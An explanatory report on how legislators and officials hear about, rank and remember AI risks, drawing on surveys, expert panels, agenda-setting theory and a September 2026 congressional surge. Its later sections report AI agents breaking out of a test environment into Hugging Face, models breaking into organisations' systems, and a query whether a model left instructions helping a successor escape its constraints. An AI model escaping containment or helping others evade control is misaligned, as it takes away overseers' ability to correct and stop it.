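# How policymakers prioritise and retain information about AI risks

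## How do policymakers hear about AI risks, and what does it mean to retain them?

Policymakers are the elected politicians, ministers, officials and staff members who shape public decisions. Few of them specialise in artificial intelligence (AI), and they learn about its risks much as they learn about flood defences or pension law, through short meetings, a few pages read before a debate, aides' summaries and newspaper articles. Scientists, campaigners, AI companies and governments' own experts all want some of their time. How much of what policymakers hear influences them depends partly on the arguments and partly on what busy people notice, still remember a month later and act on. Psychologists and political scientists have studied these processes for decades, mostly on subjects other than AI.

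### The risks in question

People sort AI risks in different ways, but four kinds come up repeatedly in the material that reaches legislatures. Present-day harms are harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, disinformation and fraud. Misuse means using an AI system to do deliberate damage. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, an eight-page booklet published in 2026 for US policymakers, lists cyberattacks, manipulated media and the spread of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons among its examples. Loss of control means people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Extinction risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes the death of all humans.

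Loss of control is probably the hardest of these to picture. The House of Lords Library, the research service of the UK's upper house, described two paths to it in a brief for a debate in January 2026. On the passive path, people stop supervising a system properly because it works too quickly or too opaquely, because they trust it too much, or because competition pushes them to automate. On the active path, the system undermines human control. It may have been designed to be hard to control, or it may be misaligned, meaning it behaves in ways that conflict with human intentions or values. The Library added that experts disagreed about when, if ever, the active path would become a significant risk.

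The categories overlap. Fraud with a cloned voice is both misuse and a present-day harm. Loss of control is one way people think extinction could come about, but it could also do much less damage. The Library noted that the damage would depend on the system's capabilities and goals. A legislator can therefore worry about loss of control and give little thought to extinction, so her answer to a survey question about one is poor evidence of her view on the other.

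On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published the best-known sentence about extinction risk in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023): "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not. The organisers kept the statement short on purpose. They explained in a preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a succinct statement might help.

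The sentence the signatories endorsed contains no mechanism, probability, date or proposal for a law. In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, described misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks, but nobody else signed those remarks. Later briefings quote the sentence and the signatories' names.

### How the risks reach a policymaker

A briefing is a short meeting, talk or document meant to inform a policymaker about an issue. Many briefings are private. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke to about 60 US lawmakers from both parties at an event that the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus helped to host (Axios, 2023). ControlAI has been briefing members of the UK's parliaments since late 2024. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat* (Ahmed, 2026) describes the group as a campaign organisation. ControlAI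 wants governments to prohibit superintelligent AI, a hypothetical kind that would outdo humans at every intellectual task. One of its policy advisors, García Martínez, published a detailed account of these meetings in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025). She saw meetings that few researchers get to see, but she was also trying to persuade her listeners, so her reports of how well they responded need more caution than her descriptions of their offices.

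In public hearings, parliamentary committees question witnesses, who both inform the members and go on record. When Liz Kendall, the UK's technology secretary, gave evidence to a House of Commons committee in December 2025, she spoke of a need for AI safety legislation but did not commit to a single AI bill.

Much of the rest arrives in writing, often after someone else has shortened it, so a legislator may never read the original study. The Lords Library estimated that its brief would take 15 minutes to read. In the United States, the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, interviewed and surveyed people who work in and around Congress. They said that committee staff judge technical information and find outside experts, and that the Congressional Research Service, Congress's own research agency, quickly compiles what others have found.

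The January 2026 debate shows how these routes overlap. In his annual speech on threats in October 2025, the head of MI5, the UK's domestic security service, mentioned future AI systems that might evade human control. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, quoted that speech in the question he put down for debate. The Library then wrote a brief that relied on the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review commissioned by 30 countries, to explain loss of control. The brief also mentioned ControlAI's campaign and the parliamentarians who supported it. A peer who read only the brief would have come across the speech, the scientific review and the campaign within 15 minutes.

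Lord Fairfax's question is also an example of framing, which means presenting an issue so that some aspects of it stand out. By quoting the head of MI5 rather than a computer scientist, he presented loss of control as a matter of national security.

It is hard to tell from the outside which route brought a risk to policymakers' attention. In July 2026 researchers at Oxford told MPs that the UK could not count on access to the most advanced AI systems, and a day later a Commons committee published a report with a similar warning. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) points out how closely the two agree. But a committee report is normally finished well before publication, so that week's briefing is unlikely to have shaped it. Earlier contacts might have, or both groups may have read the same news.

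The press, lobbyists and constituents bring AI to policymakers' attention unprompted. García Martínez brings recent newspaper articles to her meetings and finds that parliamentarians usually ask to keep them. Several MPs and staff members told her that technology firms often lobby them about the benefits of AI. Her later account, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, cites another advocate's count that Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon had a combined 299 federal lobbyists in the United States in 2024. That figure seems to include everyone who lobbied for the companies on any subject, so it overstates their lobbying on AI. Constituents also write to policymakers, some of them using an email tool that ControlAI provides.

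### How little room there is

Attention, the time and thought a person or institution gives to a matter, is scarce in a British MP's office. According to García Martínez, an MP typically has 3 to 5 staff, many of whom deal mainly with constituents' problems. Members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures have 2 to 4. Members of the House of Lords often have fewer, and some have none. She estimates that 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from asking a chatbot for help with small tasks such as a speech.

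García Martínez's staffing figures are one visitor's impression, but they are close to the official ones. The Independent Parliamentary Standards Authority (IPSA), which funds MPs' offices, calculates the staffing budget to cover five full-time employees (*Staffing*). In a written answer to a parliamentary question, Nichols (2026, *Independent Parliamentary Standards Authority*) called this a "notional" office and said that many MPs employ more than five people. The range therefore extends somewhat higher than García Martínez suggests. Nobody knows how much staff time goes on constituents. PoliticsHome reports that MPs claim to handle tens of thousands of cases a year, but that reliable data do not exist.

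Members of the US House of Representatives have far larger offices, which the law capped at 18 permanent and 4 additional staff when the House Office of Inspector General (2021) reviewed the limit. Even so, in a 2023 survey of senior congressional staff, 81% said that the demands of the job overwhelmed them (Goldschmidt, 2024, *State of the Congress 2024*). Only 138 of roughly 2,700 people replied, though, and the percentages exclude anyone who gave a neutral answer or did not know, which may well inflate them. The Fulcrum notes that the share "very satisfied" with their access to nonpartisan expertise rose from 12% in 2022 to 32% in the same 2023 survey. It had been 24% in a 2016 survey cited in *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (Kornberg and Kinsella, 2023), so it may just be fluctuating. None of these surveys included questions about AI.

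Institutions also have limited attention. An institution's agenda is the set of issues it is actively dealing with, and political scientists have theories about how issues get onto an agenda and fall off it. Salience is how prominent an issue is in someone's thoughts at a given moment. García Martínez saw the salience of deepfakes rise among parliamentarians after new tools let people make sexualised images in large numbers. An issue can be salient to MPs without being on Parliament's agenda, or the reverse. For example, Parliament may debate AI on a day when most members are thinking about a by-election.

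### Five outcomes that people confuse

Recall means bringing information to mind when it is no longer present. Retention is broader and means that information, or its effect on beliefs and actions, lasts for days, months or years. An advocate who claims that a briefing "worked" may mean that the policymaker noticed the message, can recall it, believes it, ranks it above other issues or has acted on it. The example of a hypothetical MP shows how much these outcomes differ.

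An MP has four staff, three of them busy with housing and visa cases. One Tuesday, two visitors brief her on AI for 45 minutes. They talk about fraud with cloned voices, then misuse by terrorists, then loss of control. She notices the part about fraud because a constituent lost her savings to a cloned voice last year, but during the rest she is thinking about a vote at four o'clock.

Suppose instead that she follows every word. Three weeks later, a local reporter asks what she thinks of AI. She remembers a list of famous names and two worried visitors, but not why they were worried. García Martínez describes this problem when she writes that an argument can persuade people in the room and be forgotten soon afterwards.

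Policymakers can remember a claim about AI risk without believing it. An MP might repeat the case about loss of control almost word for word and still think it is wrong. One parliamentarian, after listening to García Martínez's team, replied that a company's board would stop any system that posed unacceptable risks. Prior views of the technology also affect how people interpret what they hear. The Federation of American Scientists distinguishes people who see AI as hype, those who see it as a powerful but normal technology, and those who expect superintelligence. It observes that the same facts about AI and cyberattacks would seem overblown to the first group, manageable to the second, and grounds for drastic regulation to the third.

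Suppose she is now convinced. In September her office picks five subjects to work on until Christmas, and AI comes sixth, below a hospital closure, the buses and three others, although her beliefs haven't changed since the summer. If the hospital gets its money, AI could move up to fifth without her learning anything new about it, because its rank also depends on the other subjects.

A backbencher who comes to see AI risk as a priority may still do nothing, because she cannot see what she could do alone. A parliamentarian once stopped García Martínez halfway through an explanation to say that he or she could go home "very aware and still not know what to do." Some actions also take more effort than others. Signing a statement takes a minute, but Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, went further and introduced a bill against superintelligent AI that ControlAI had drawn up. *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent'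 AI*, a report by the law firm Pinsent Masons, notes that such bills very rarely become law.

These steps can also happen out of order. The MP might sign a statement because a colleague she trusts has signed it, without understanding the argument well. García Martínez treats a public stance as a sign that a parliamentarian understands the issue and cares about it. But she also reports that MPs found it easier to engage once they saw trusted colleagues involved, which gives them a reason to sign that has little to do with understanding. Or the MP might forget the whole briefing but keep a vague wariness that affects how she votes two years later. A memory test would miss that kind of retention.

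### Which outcome each kind of study measures

Researchers rarely measure more than one or two of the five outcomes at once, and some of the methods fit politicians better than others.

| Kind of study | What researchers record | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys and interviews about AI risks | Stated concern and stated priorities | Believing, ranking |
| Counts of hearings, speeches and bills | An institution's use of its time | Ranking and acting, by the institution as a whole |
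| Memory experiments | What people can reproduce or recognise after a delay | Recalling |
| Field experiments with politicians and officials | Opened emails and attendance; beliefs before and after; votes and adopted policies | Noticing, believing or acting, depending on the design |
| Tests of messages and framing | Agreement, concern or support for a policy after reading | Believing, sometimes ranking |
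| Experiments on crowding out (the loss of concern for one risk because another has gained it) | Concern about one risk after reading about another | Believing, ranking |
| Advocates' own records | Signatures, introductions, parliamentary questions | Acting |

The timing of a measurement matters as much as the choice of outcome. Researchers learn nothing about retention if they question people minutes after showing them a message, however carefully they measure belief. Counts of hearings cover years, but they cannot show whether a particular member remembers what a witness said.

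Nobody appears to have measured what policymakers recall from a briefing on AI risk. Most research on recall has studied other people and other topics. Applying it to an MP or a minister assumes that their memories work much like everyone else's, but that they have more to remember.

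## Which AI risks do policymakers put first?

Pollsters have asked policymakers far more often whether governments should regulate AI than which of its risks worry them most. The most detailed answers about risks come from local politicians in the United States and people who work or used to work in US national security, rather than from national legislators.

### Local politicians in the United States

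*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials from counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. CivicPulse, a nonprofit that polls local politicians, drew a random sample of 524 officials in spring 2022 and another of 504 a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys.

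Each official saw a random selection from a list of 17 outcomes and said whether AI would increase or decrease them, or improve or worsen them, between 2025 and 2050. The officials did not rank the outcomes. Across both years, 83% expected AI to lead to more surveillance, 69% to more misinformation, 64% to weaker data security, 59% to more political polarisation, 56% to a higher probability of war between great powers and 48% to fewer local jobs.

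These percentages show how many officials expected each outcome, not how much it worried them. An official might be nearly certain about surveillance but worry more about war. The list also left out loss of control and extinction, so the survey doesn't show whether local officials worried about either.

The officials' policy preferences mostly matched their expectations. Among them, 80% supported stricter data privacy rules, 76% supported retraining for workers at risk from automation, and 72% supported regulation to make AI systems safe, robust and fair. A universal basic income was the only proposal that a majority opposed.

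Among the officials surveyed, support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023. It went from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The share who thought AI's overall effect up to 2100 would be negative rose from 35% to 55%. The release of ChatGPT is the obvious explanation for these changes, but Hatz and colleagues could not rule out others. Over half of the officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. These figures are dated, because the second survey is more than three years old.

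### Congress, Westminster and Brussels

More recent polls of congressional staff provide little information about particular AI risks. For the April 2026 edition of Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), pollsters asked senior staff which issues would matter most to voters in the midterm elections. Of those polled, 93% put inflation in the top three and 6% put AI and data centres there. Only 11% in the same poll thought Congress was likely to pass a federal AI framework. Staff were guessing about voters and Congress, so their answers don't show which AI risks worry them or their bosses.

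In an older edition of Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill*, 63% of senior staff said it was important to their member that Congress prioritise legislation on AI risks, but only 13% expected AI regulation to pass that year. The poll's samples are small. *The Canvass Capitol Hill November 2025 Edition* (2025), for instance, covered 85 people.

Another poll, CNCT's Capitol Pulse, covers congressional aides more broadly. According to HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS*, 86% wanted government rather than private industry to take the lead in regulating AI, including 77% of Republicans' aides and 96% of Democrats'. The article gives no sample size, and its figures by age, 88% for aides over 30 and 94% for younger ones, are hard to reconcile with the total because both are above 86%. HillFaith and the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State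 Hybrid for AI* (2026) both report that 57% preferred a mixture of federal and state rules. HillFaith also notes almost no difference between the parties on this question.

Members of Congress sound more divided in public. For NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, a journalist collected their statements and bills and found that views now largely follow party lines, with Democrats wanting more guardrails and most Republicans preferring a hands-off approach. The aides' answers don't necessarily contradict this, because a Republican aide can think that regulating AI is the government's job and still want very little regulation.

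The risks politicians raise unprompted are another kind of evidence. At a House roundtable on AI, Representative Yassamin Ansari raised the use of AI in the war with Iran, its energy consumption and its possible effects on the climate, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min). In the January 2026 debate in the House of Lords, Lord Fairfax urged ministers to protect humanity from superintelligence, named extinction among the risks and said he feared there might be only about five years to act (Parallel Parliament, 2026). But his own question led to the debate, and peers choose whether to speak in one, so their speeches are not a representative sample of the House.

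Nobody appears to have surveyed British MPs or members of the European Parliament about which AI risks they put first. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the UK's National Risk Register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-running problem rather than a sudden emergency (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

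For Europe, the nearest substitute is a panel of experts. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a study of the future of European AI governance, reports that 55% of the panel were especially concerned about concentration of power, 46% about disinformation and 41% about algorithmic discrimination. Several members said they worried more about near-term and medium-term risks than existential ones. However, the researchers had asked about risks to democratic societies, which probably made the panel more likely to name concentration of power and disinformation.

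### National security practitioners

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the most useful recent survey, which covers a mix of policymakers and specialists. The respondents were 111 US national security practitioners, surveyed between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, and about one in six of that group had experience in Congress.

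The practitioners ranked their top three AI threats to US national security from a list. In their top three, 72% included misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, and 51% included automated disinformation. Weaknesses in the cybersecurity of AI systems tied at 39% with humans gradually ceding agency to AI, which resembles the passive path to loss of control.

Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, though the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. But most put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years below 1%.

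The web summary of the survey, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, misstates one of these results. It reports that 33% of respondents expected AI to escape human control within ten years. In the full report, 33% is the median respondent's estimate of the probability that this will happen.

The sample has obvious biases. The researchers recruited through professional networks, and people who already worry about AI were probably more likely to spend 30 to 50 minutes on the questions. The Future of Life Institute, which published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, supported the survey. The survey also closed on 15 July, shortly before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems. By September, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and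 beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) described growing concern that developers might lose control of their models, with proposals from both parties. If the researchers repeated the survey today, loss of control might well rank higher.

### How experts rank the risks

In a Delphi study, researchers put the same questions to a panel several times. Between rounds, panel members see the others' anonymous answers and reasons and can change their own answers, but the panel does not have to agree at the end. Anonymity makes it harder to defer to a famous colleague, and the extra rounds help to separate real disagreement from misread questions.

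For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. For each risk within their expertise, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. An expert who gave the five levels 10, 10, 30, 30 and 20 points would give the risk an average severity of 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.4.

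These are the five risks with the highest average severity if companies and governments carry on as they are:

| Risk | Average severity (out of 5) | Chance of catastrophe within five years |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics (a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems) | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
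| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The top and bottom of this list are only 0.05 points apart, so the five risks are nearly tied. Sorting by the chance of catastrophe changes the order. The order changes again in a second scenario, in which companies and governments take practical, cost-effective precautions. In that scenario, the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics falls to 7%, below the chances for environmental harm (12%) and for inequality and unemployment (11%).

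The percentages are probably too high. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that subject experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it.

Experts from all fields also chose the three risks that most concerned them for the next five years. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), followed by centralisation of power (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and loss of consensus reality (21.6% each). Each expert chose three of 24 risks, so random choices would have given each risk about 12.5%. Weapons and cyberattacks received about twice that share, but nearly three quarters of the experts left them out of their top three.

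This list does not fully match the severity ratings. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth among top concerns but 20th for severity. Saeri and colleagues offer two possible explanations. One is salience, meaning that experts may have chosen whatever came easily to mind when picking concerns outside their own fields. They rated severity only within those fields but could choose concerns from all 24 risks. For example, a bioweapons specialist who uses a chatbot every day and sees colleagues trust it too much would often be reminded of overreliance.

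The other explanation is that the severity scale doesn't measure something experts care about. It covers ten areas of harm, including physical injury, financial loss, privacy and damage to democratic norms. A gradual loss of human skills doesn't fit easily into any of them. If that is why overreliance scores low on severity, the experts' concern may be reasonable.

Comparing specialists in overreliance with everyone else might separate the two explanations. If salience is responsible, people outside the field should choose overreliance more often than specialists do. If the scale is responsible, specialists should choose it often too, despite their own low severity ratings. The study's data are public, so this comparison may be possible.

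An earlier study, *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch et al., 2024), recruited 400 registered US voters and 120 experts who had published at leading machine learning conferences in October 2023. Participants separately judged how likely each of 18 scenarios was in the next decade or two and how much impact it would have. Voters rated both likelihood and impact higher than experts did, but both groups generally rated existential risks as much less likely and much more damaging than economic or ethical ones. Only 120 of the 8,000 invited experts took part, so the expert figures in particular are rough.

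### Why the ranking depends on the method

Someone who wants a single list of priorities has to combine likelihood and severity, and the order then depends heavily on the severity scale. On the impact slider that Gruetzemacher and colleagues used, "moderate" sits at 50 and "catastrophic" at 100. Suppose a voter thinks a loss of privacy is 60% likely and would have a moderate impact, while extinction is 2% likely and catastrophic. Multiplying gives 30 for privacy and 2 for extinction. If she counts expected deaths instead, a 2% chance of losing about 8 billion people comes to 160 million, while the loss of privacy comes to almost none. Saeri and colleagues' scale has a similar ceiling. Its top level starts at a million deaths, so extinction can't score higher than a disaster that kills a million people.

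The ranking also depends on how researchers divide up the risks. The Delphi study lists disinformation and loss of consensus reality separately, though they have a lot in common. If the researchers had merged them, between 22.1% and 43.7% of experts would have chosen the combined risk, depending on how many had picked both. It could easily have ranked above weapons and cyberattacks.

A fixed list reminds people of risks they might not have thought of but hides the ones it omits, while an open question is more likely to pick up whatever is on their minds that day. The security practitioners answered both kinds. From a list of threats, 39% chose humans ceding agency to AI. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked them to describe in their own words the biggest gap in their community's understanding of AI, they wrote most often about the speed of change. The two questions had different subjects,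 so the contrast only hints at how much the format matters.

The order of the items can also affect the result, since people tend to favour options near the top of a written list. Gruetzemacher and colleagues shuffled their scenarios for each participant, but the security practitioners all saw their options in the same order. Misuse led by 21 percentage points, which is probably too much for order alone to explain, but order could explain the tie for third place.

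The studies also used different time horizons, five years in the Delphi study and 25 in the survey of local officials, so the two groups' answers would not be directly comparable even if they had rated the same risks. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous in the 2040s should give that danger a low score over five years and a much higher one over 25.

### Do policymakers worry about the wrong risks?

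Showing that policymakers worry about the wrong risks would require a reasonably settled view of the right ones, which experts don't have. Experts differ widely on which risk concerns them most, and they rate the leading risks as almost equally severe.

Experts' and policymakers' priorities look fairly similar where they can be roughly compared. Weapons and cyberattacks led the experts' concerns, and the security practitioners also put that kind of misuse first. Disinformation ranked high with both groups, and most local officials expected more misinformation. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because the practitioners were asked about national security, which makes answers about adversaries more likely. Also, 93% of them had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy in some form, so they may resemble the Delphi experts more than they resemble a typical legislator.

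A policymaker can also accept the experts' severity ratings and still have different priorities, because some risks are easier for her to reduce than others. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how easy each risk would be to reduce. A county commissioner can vote on police cameras but can do almost nothing about war between great powers, so she has good reason to spend more time on surveillance even if she thinks war would be far worse.

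A narrower criticism, that some policymakers ignore a risk altogether, is easier to defend. Specialists put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities at about one in five within five years. Even if the true figure is a tenth of that, a minister who has never considered the risk has missed something important. However, surveys of policymakers can rarely support this criticism, because most had no questions about dangerous capabilities or loss of control. A fair test would present legislators and experts with the same risks in random order, with the same time horizon, and include separate questions about likelihood, severity and what each person could do about them.

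## How does an issue win and lose a legislature's attention?

Even a good survey shows only which risks policymakers put first in the month they answered it, and priorities can change faster than pollsters can measure them. In September 2026, dozens of members of the US Congress called for urgent action on AI within three days of a departing researcher's online post. By early December, Congress had passed no law in response, and many members were focused on a different AI story. Political scientists have tried for decades to explain such surges. Their four best-known explanations come from research on other subjects, such as budgets, health, transport and the environment.

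### Limited minds and slow institutions

Herbert Simon, an American political scientist and economist, argued in *Administrative Behavior* (1947) and later work that nobody has the time, knowledge or mental capacity to compare all their options and pick the best. Many economists of his day assumed that people did this. Simon called reasoning within these limits bounded rationality. People deal with very few matters at once and usually start looking for a solution only when something falls below the standard they expect. They then stop at the first option that seems good enough, which Simon called satisficing.

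Suppose a legislator hears that a chatbot gave a constituent dangerous medical advice. She asks an aide for ideas, finds the third one acceptable and agrees to support it. She then goes back to a dispute about a bus route without reading the seventh idea, which might have been much better.

Organisations get around these limits by dividing up the work, so one committee can study farming while another studies defence. But party leaders and the full chamber still take up only a few subjects at a time, so most of what the committees learn goes no further.

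If Simon was right, politicians will tend to neglect a risk that has not yet caused a disaster, however good the evidence for it, because nobody starts looking until something falls below their standard. The main exception is a risk that somebody has the job of monitoring. An official whose duty is to monitor dangerous AI capabilities will look for them even in a year without incidents, though he still has to get his minister to listen.

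Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner applied Simon's ideas to whole governments in *The Politics of Attention* (2005), arguing that governments underreact to most information and overreact to some of it. One reason is limited attention, and another is friction, their term for the rules and habits that make any change difficult, such as committee stages, second chambers and vetoes. Warnings too weak to overcome this friction have no visible effect, but the underlying problem may keep growing.

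Suppose that over six months a legislature receives news that a problem has grown by 1, 0, 2, 1, 0 and 4 points. Without friction, it would change its policy each month to match the news. With friction, it might act only once the gap between the problem and the policy exceeds 5 points. The gap grows to 1, 1, 3, 4, 4 and then 8, so the legislature does nothing for five months and then makes a change of 8. To someone who started watching in the sixth month, a change of 8 in response to 4 points of news would look like panic, but half of the change responds to growth in the earlier months.

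Real overreaction happens too. Politicians watch each other, and once a few prominent ones take up an issue, others join in to avoid looking complacent.

The main evidence for this account comes from budgets. Jones and Baumgartner found that most yearly changes in categories of US federal spending were tiny and a few were enormous, with fewer medium-sized changes than a bell curve would have. Friction would produce this pattern, but so could other things, such as an occasional war. Their account implies that a risk that has not yet caused a disaster will be neglected for a long time and then get a sudden burst of attention, perhaps after a fairly minor event. In an earlier book, *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), they argued that such bursts often create agencies and rules that outlast the attention.

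### Windows and cycles

John Kingdon wanted to know why some subjects come up for decision while others, just as serious, do not. He interviewed people who worked on US health and transport policy in the late 1970s. His book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three "streams" that run mostly independently. In the problem stream, people learn from statistics, complaints or a crisis that something is wrong. In the policy stream, specialists work on solutions, often for years before anyone wants them. The political stream consists of elections, the public mood and pressure from organised groups.

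An issue has its best chance when the three streams come together, which Kingdon called a policy window. For example, a dam safety bill might stall until a dam cracks in the same year that a sympathetic party takes power. Someone still has to connect the bill to the crack, usually an advocate or legislator who has been waiting with a proposal. Windows tend to close quickly, because another crisis arrives or people feel they have already dealt with the problem.

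Kingdon's account is more encouraging for people worried about a disaster that has not happened. A crisis is only one way to get a problem noticed, and an election can open a policy window without one. But advocates need a workable proposal before the window opens, since they will have little time to write one afterwards.

The economist Anthony Downs was more pessimistic. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), an essay about the environment, he described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. At first only experts and campaigners care about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people feel confident that society can solve it. Next they learn what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Interest then declines as people become discouraged, threatened or bored. Finally the issue gets little attention for a long time, with occasional revivals, although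 Downs thought that programmes created during the alarm often survived.

Downs expected this cycle only for problems that most people do not suffer from, that are caused by arrangements benefiting a majority or a powerful minority, and that are not exciting enough to hold an audience for long. Extinction risk from AI meets the first condition, because nobody has yet suffered from it. It probably meets the second, because companies, investors and many users gain from rapid progress. It is doubtful that it meets the third. If the cycle applies, alarm about extinction should fade once people understand what they would have to give up to slow AI down. But AI systems keep becoming more capable, so new incidents might restart the cycle before it finishes.

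### What individual politicians pick out

These accounts do not explain why one legislator reads a message that another deletes. Stefaan Walgrave, a political scientist at the University of Antwerp, has studied how individual politicians select information, though not about AI. For *Surviving Information Overload* (2017), he and Yves Dejaeghere interviewed Belgian ministers and party leaders. These politicians relied on staff to filter information and on simple rules, such as checking whether a matter fell within their field or fitted their party's ideas. Politicians do not always know why they ignored something, so interviews may miss some of the reasons. In a later experiment with politicians from Belgium, Canada and Israel, Walgrave and other colleagues found that how a message presented a problem also affected how much attention it got.

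If politicians select information in this way, warnings about extinction are at a disadvantage, because extinction would affect everyone and so falls within almost no politician's field. A member of an agriculture committee has an obvious reason to read about crop disease but not about loss of control of AI.

Strong scientific evidence may not help much at this stage either. *Does scientific evidence capture the attention of policymakers?*, a 2021 post by Rincón García on the *Evidence & Policy* blog, describes a field experiment with members of the European Parliament. She ran the experiment within a real advocacy campaign in April 2018, so the politicians were responding to ordinary lobbying. Information based on ideas drew more of their attention than empirical information. They responded to the announcement that a message contained ideas, rather than to the content itself. The result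 held for men and women, across political groups, and for supporters and opponents of the policy.

The experiment measured what politicians notice, so evidence may still persuade those who read it. Rincón García's preliminary interviews suggest that evidence becomes crucial later, when policymakers have to defend a proposal. If the same is true of AI, "a plan for testing dangerous models" would be a better subject line for an email to an MEP than "new findings on dangerous models". The findings would still need to be ready by the time the MEP first has to defend the plan to a colleague.

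### The surge of September 2026

Congress had some warning before September. In June 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require AI developers to report incidents and undergo independent audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. That month, John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, said a bill he was preparing would address "catastrophic risks", The Indian Express later reported. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 10 August that House Democrats wanted to know, among other things, whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints.

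On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation. He wrote on X that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%. An insider giving up his job and issuing a warning is easy to picture, which may have helped the warning spread.

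Proposals followed within a day. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* lists many of them. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI, and Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, wanted a new federal regulator. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who leads a subcommittee on disaster management, told OpenAI that his panel was investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, called for urgent talks with China.

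Some of these ideas were older than Coxon's message. The week before, House Democrats Ted Lieu and Bill Foster had met their party's leader, Hakeem Jeffries, to discuss a select committee (a temporary committee devoted to one subject). Lieu already had a bill to require a "kill switch", a way for people to shut an AI system down.

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, invited senators of both parties to a private briefing on 16 September. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists three speakers for the hour-long session: Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the break-in. Nobody from the large AI companies was due to speak. There appears to be no public record of which senators came or what they remembered afterwards.

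Members responded to Coxon differently. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes the senior Democrat on one House committee, who spoke anonymously and said that people who bring "extreme predictions" usually undermine their own credibility. This lawmaker still supported a select committee, because staff would waste time learning about AI when the panel could "do that work for me". This is Simon's division of labour, and it shows why a briefing can fail even with someone who agrees that Congress should understand AI better. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risks "scary stuff" on television, but he also shared posts questioning whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that warn about AI. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own.

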